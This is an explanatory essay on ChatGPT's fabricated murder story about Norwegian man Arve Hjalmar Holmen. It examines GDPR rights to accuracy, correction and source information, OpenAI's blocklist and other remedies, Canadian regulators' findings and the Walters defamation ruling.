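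Silicon UK reports that Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" in August 2024, among other prompts. The complaint that the Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him reproduces the answer. According to ChatGPT, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020, and Holmen had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

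None of this happened, but Holmen's home town is Trondheim and he does have three sons. According to the complaint, the age gap in the story is also close to the real one.

### True details in a false story

The murder story and the true details may have different origins. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb checked newspaper archives and other sources and found no real crime behind the story. ChatGPT therefore probably didn't copy it from an article about Holmen, although articles about other families may have contributed. Neowin suggests that the model followed a pattern it had learned from crime reports, but calls this speculation.

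The true details in ChatGPT's false story about Holmen could have come from a web page about his family, from one of his earlier prompts, or from a guess. The complaint redacts the link to the conversation, so outsiders can't check the prompts. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and an obvious guess for someone with a Norwegian name. Three sons would be harder to guess. But ChatGPT answers questions about many people, so some of its guesses could match by chance, and people whose false stories match their lives are more likely to complain.

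OpenAI could narrow this down by searching its training text for Holmen's name, but outsiders can't.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies in Norway as well as in the EU. It places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Three provisions are relevant to a false claim about a person:

- Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to ensure that inaccurate data "are erased or rectified without delay".
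- Article 16 gives people a right to the "rectification of inaccurate personal data" about them.
- Article 15 gives them access to their data. If the controller didn't collect the data from them, this includes "any available information as to their source".

Holmen's complaint relies only on the first. It asks the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also asks for temporary limits on processing his data and suggests a fine. It doesn't ask where the story came from. noyb raised the right of access only in its public statement, *AI hallucinations* (2025), which accuses OpenAI of not complying with Article 15.

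All of these rights apply only if the false story is personal data. In the October 2026 analysis *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person qualifies, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The answer about Holmen gave his full name and read like a news report, so it would be hard to argue that it appeared fictional.

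### What "source" could mean here

The right to information about a source is easy to apply when a company has bought an address list, because the company can name the seller. When no document states a claim, its "source" could be the documents that made the claim more probable, which might be thousands of crime reports that never mention Holmen. It could also be the collections of text that OpenAI trained on, but Holmen would learn little about his own case from their names. Or it could be the model itself, if the model generated the claim without copying it.

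The right also covers only "available" information, so a company that has never traced a claim could argue that it has none to give. Neither noyb complaint against OpenAI is known to have settled whether a company must first carry out a search or an expensive influence calculation.

The right is more useful for the true details. If a page in the training data named Holmen's town and children, OpenAI could find it by text search and tell him. About the murders, OpenAI might honestly reply that it had found no document reporting them and that the model had probably generated the claim, but it would have to run the search first.

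As with the seahorse emoji, later publicity makes such a search harder to interpret, because many news articles since March 2025 have repeated the murder story while reporting that it is false. noyb also points out that ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so the false answer itself could have entered a later model's training data.

### The birth date OpenAI would not correct

noyb had asked about sources in an earlier case. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. A birth date is the kind of arbitrary fact that, in the theory of Kalai and colleagues, a model has to guess if it hasn't learned it. TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable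 errors'* reports noyb's objection that ChatGPT gave wrong dates instead of telling users that it lacked the data.

According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because this was impossible, but could block data on certain prompts. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) quotes the company as arguing that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". noyb also claims that OpenAI "cannot say where the data comes from". Fortune's summary of the complaint makes the weaker claim that OpenAI didn't disclose what data had led to the false date, since a company may fail to disclose something it could find out.

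An earlier Polish complaint was also about access. In *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, Gawronski (2023) accused OpenAI of failing to respect Lukasz Olejnik's right to his data and to information about its processing. Olejnik writes that OpenAI did not give him information.

Canadian regulators later obtained a more detailed account of what OpenAI can look up. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives people access to information in its training datasets only if it can verify that the information relates directly and uniquely to them. Otherwise, for example when someone has a common name, it tells them only whether their name appears in the data. So OpenAI can search its training data for a name. For Schrems, that search might return thousands of documents without showing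 which, if any, influenced the date. For a private person with a rare name, it might come close to identifying the source.

### Blocking an answer and correcting a model

OpenAI said in the Canadian investigation that it assesses correction requests case by case. When technical limits prevent a correction, it adds the person's verified information to a "blocklist", which keeps that information out of ChatGPT's answers. For deletion requests, it uses the blocklist and filters the information out of future training runs. It said "untraining" a model is not currently feasible because the model doesn't store copies of its training data.

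These measures change different things, and so do the two others that come up in the Holmen case:

| Measure | What it changes | Effect on a fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | ChatGPT's output | Users no longer see the claim, but the model may still generate it |
| Web search | The text the model reads before answering | The model can answer from real pages, but may repeat the claim with search off |
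| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | The claim becomes less probable, though perhaps not in every wording |
| Filtering future training text | Later models | The current model stays the same, and there may be no false document to remove |

According to noyb, ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer now that it looks people up online, but the incorrect data may remain in the system. The group argues that the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as much as to data it shows to users.

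That argument is strongest for a copied claim, which the model may have memorised. If ChatGPT invented the murders while answering, it may never have stored a statement that Holmen killed his sons, only parameters that made such a story likely when someone asked about him. Hiding the answer doesn't change those parameters, so noyb is right that blocking an answer doesn't correct it, but it's unclear what OpenAI would have to erase.

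To meet the complaint's request for accurate results about Holmen, a model would need to learn about the private life of a man who isn't a public figure. Fine-tuning it to reply that it has no reliable information about him would be a better remedy, since it would remove the falsehood without using more of his data.

### How regulators have responded

noyb tried to keep the Holmen case in Norway. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads on cross-border complaints, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. The complaint argues that this office mostly does sales work and that the decisions about ChatGPT are made in the United States. The argument failed to keep the case in Norway. noyb's record of the case shows that the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. It lists no later step, and the case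 was still pending more than 18 months after noyb filed it.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. The report's observations on AI technologies have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. The omission is weak evidence about how the Commission will rule, because supervising companies is separate from deciding complaints.

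In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after an investigation that began in 2023. All but Quebec's found that OpenAI had breached accuracy requirements. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never assessed the general accuracy of their output about individuals. Its warnings weren't prominent enough, and users often had no reliable way to check an answer. All four regulators also found that OpenAI gave people inadequate means to access, correct and delete their information. They called the blocklist a pragmatic solution, but said it leaves gaps when OpenAI can't verify that the information is about the person asking.

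In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI argues that it complied with privacy laws in most respects, but it has agreed to changes. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that the company had six months to explain better how users can challenge the accuracy of an answer, and that it now masks names and phone numbers in training text. Masking should make it harder for a model to learn about private people. Whether it also reduces invented stories about them depends on whether the model declines to answer when asked about an unfamiliar name.

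The regulators could reach their findings on accuracy without tracing a single false statement, because they judged OpenAI's testing, warnings and procedures.

### A court that did not need the source

An American court also decided a case about a fabricated accusation without asking where the accusation came from. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the journalist Frederick Riehl was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit when it generated a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation.

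There is an obvious guess about the origin of this claim. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, mentions that Walters was a media spokesperson for the organisation, so true articles may have linked the two names in the training data. The court had no need to test this. In May 2025, it ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen ChatGPT's warnings, knew that it sometimes invented things, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
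- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been less careful than a reasonable publisher. The court rejected his argument that releasing a model known to make errors was negligent in itself.
- As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified, unchallenged, to its efforts to reduce hallucinations.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

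OpenAI had asked for this result in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes OpenAI's argument that "the outcome would be the same if it involved a newspaper, book, or blog".

Goldman, a law professor, thinks the suit is so weak that it offers only limited guidance for other cases. If another claimant were a private person whose employer believed the accusation, its source could matter in deciding fault. If OpenAI had trained on a page it knew was false, evidence that the model had copied the page would help show carelessness.

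Holmen read the story himself, but defamation law generally requires a statement to reach someone other than the person it describes. The GDPR has no such requirement, so he can complain about inaccurate data even if nobody else saw it.

### What each party needs from an explanation

Holmen mainly needs the story to stop and others to know that it is false, and neither depends on finding its source. A block or a web search can suppress the answer, and public records can show that the crime never happened. But he told noyb he is most scared that somebody could read the story and believe it, since some people think there is no smoke without fire. To reassure him, OpenAI would have to tell him whether any document in its training data accuses him. If one did, he could ask the website to remove it, and other models trained on the same page might repeat the accusation. Only a search of the training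 data can properly establish whether such a document exists. noyb's search of newspaper archives is the best substitute available to an outsider.

To fix the error, OpenAI needs to know what kind it is. It would remove the source document if the model copied an accusation, improve how the model handles names if it confused two people, and train it to decline to answer if it invented the story. OpenAI could investigate without tracing the source by asking the same version of the model about Holmen several hundred times, then about other ordinary Norwegians and invented Norwegian names. If many of the answers across these names were crime stories, the cause would be a general tendency to guess. If only Holmen's name produced murder stories, a search for documents about him would be worthwhile. OpenAI can run these tests only if it kept the version that gave the original answer.

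A regulator has to decide whether a company took every reasonable step. Error rates, warnings and records of how the company handled complaints are more useful for this than the origin of one sentence. The regulator can order the company to measure how often its model invents accusations against private people, and to show that a correction works when users rephrase the question. None of this requires tracing the training data, but resolving a dispute over access requires some tracing. If OpenAI told Holmen that it had no information about the story's source, the regulator would need to know which datasets OpenAI had searched, and whether it had looked only for his full name.
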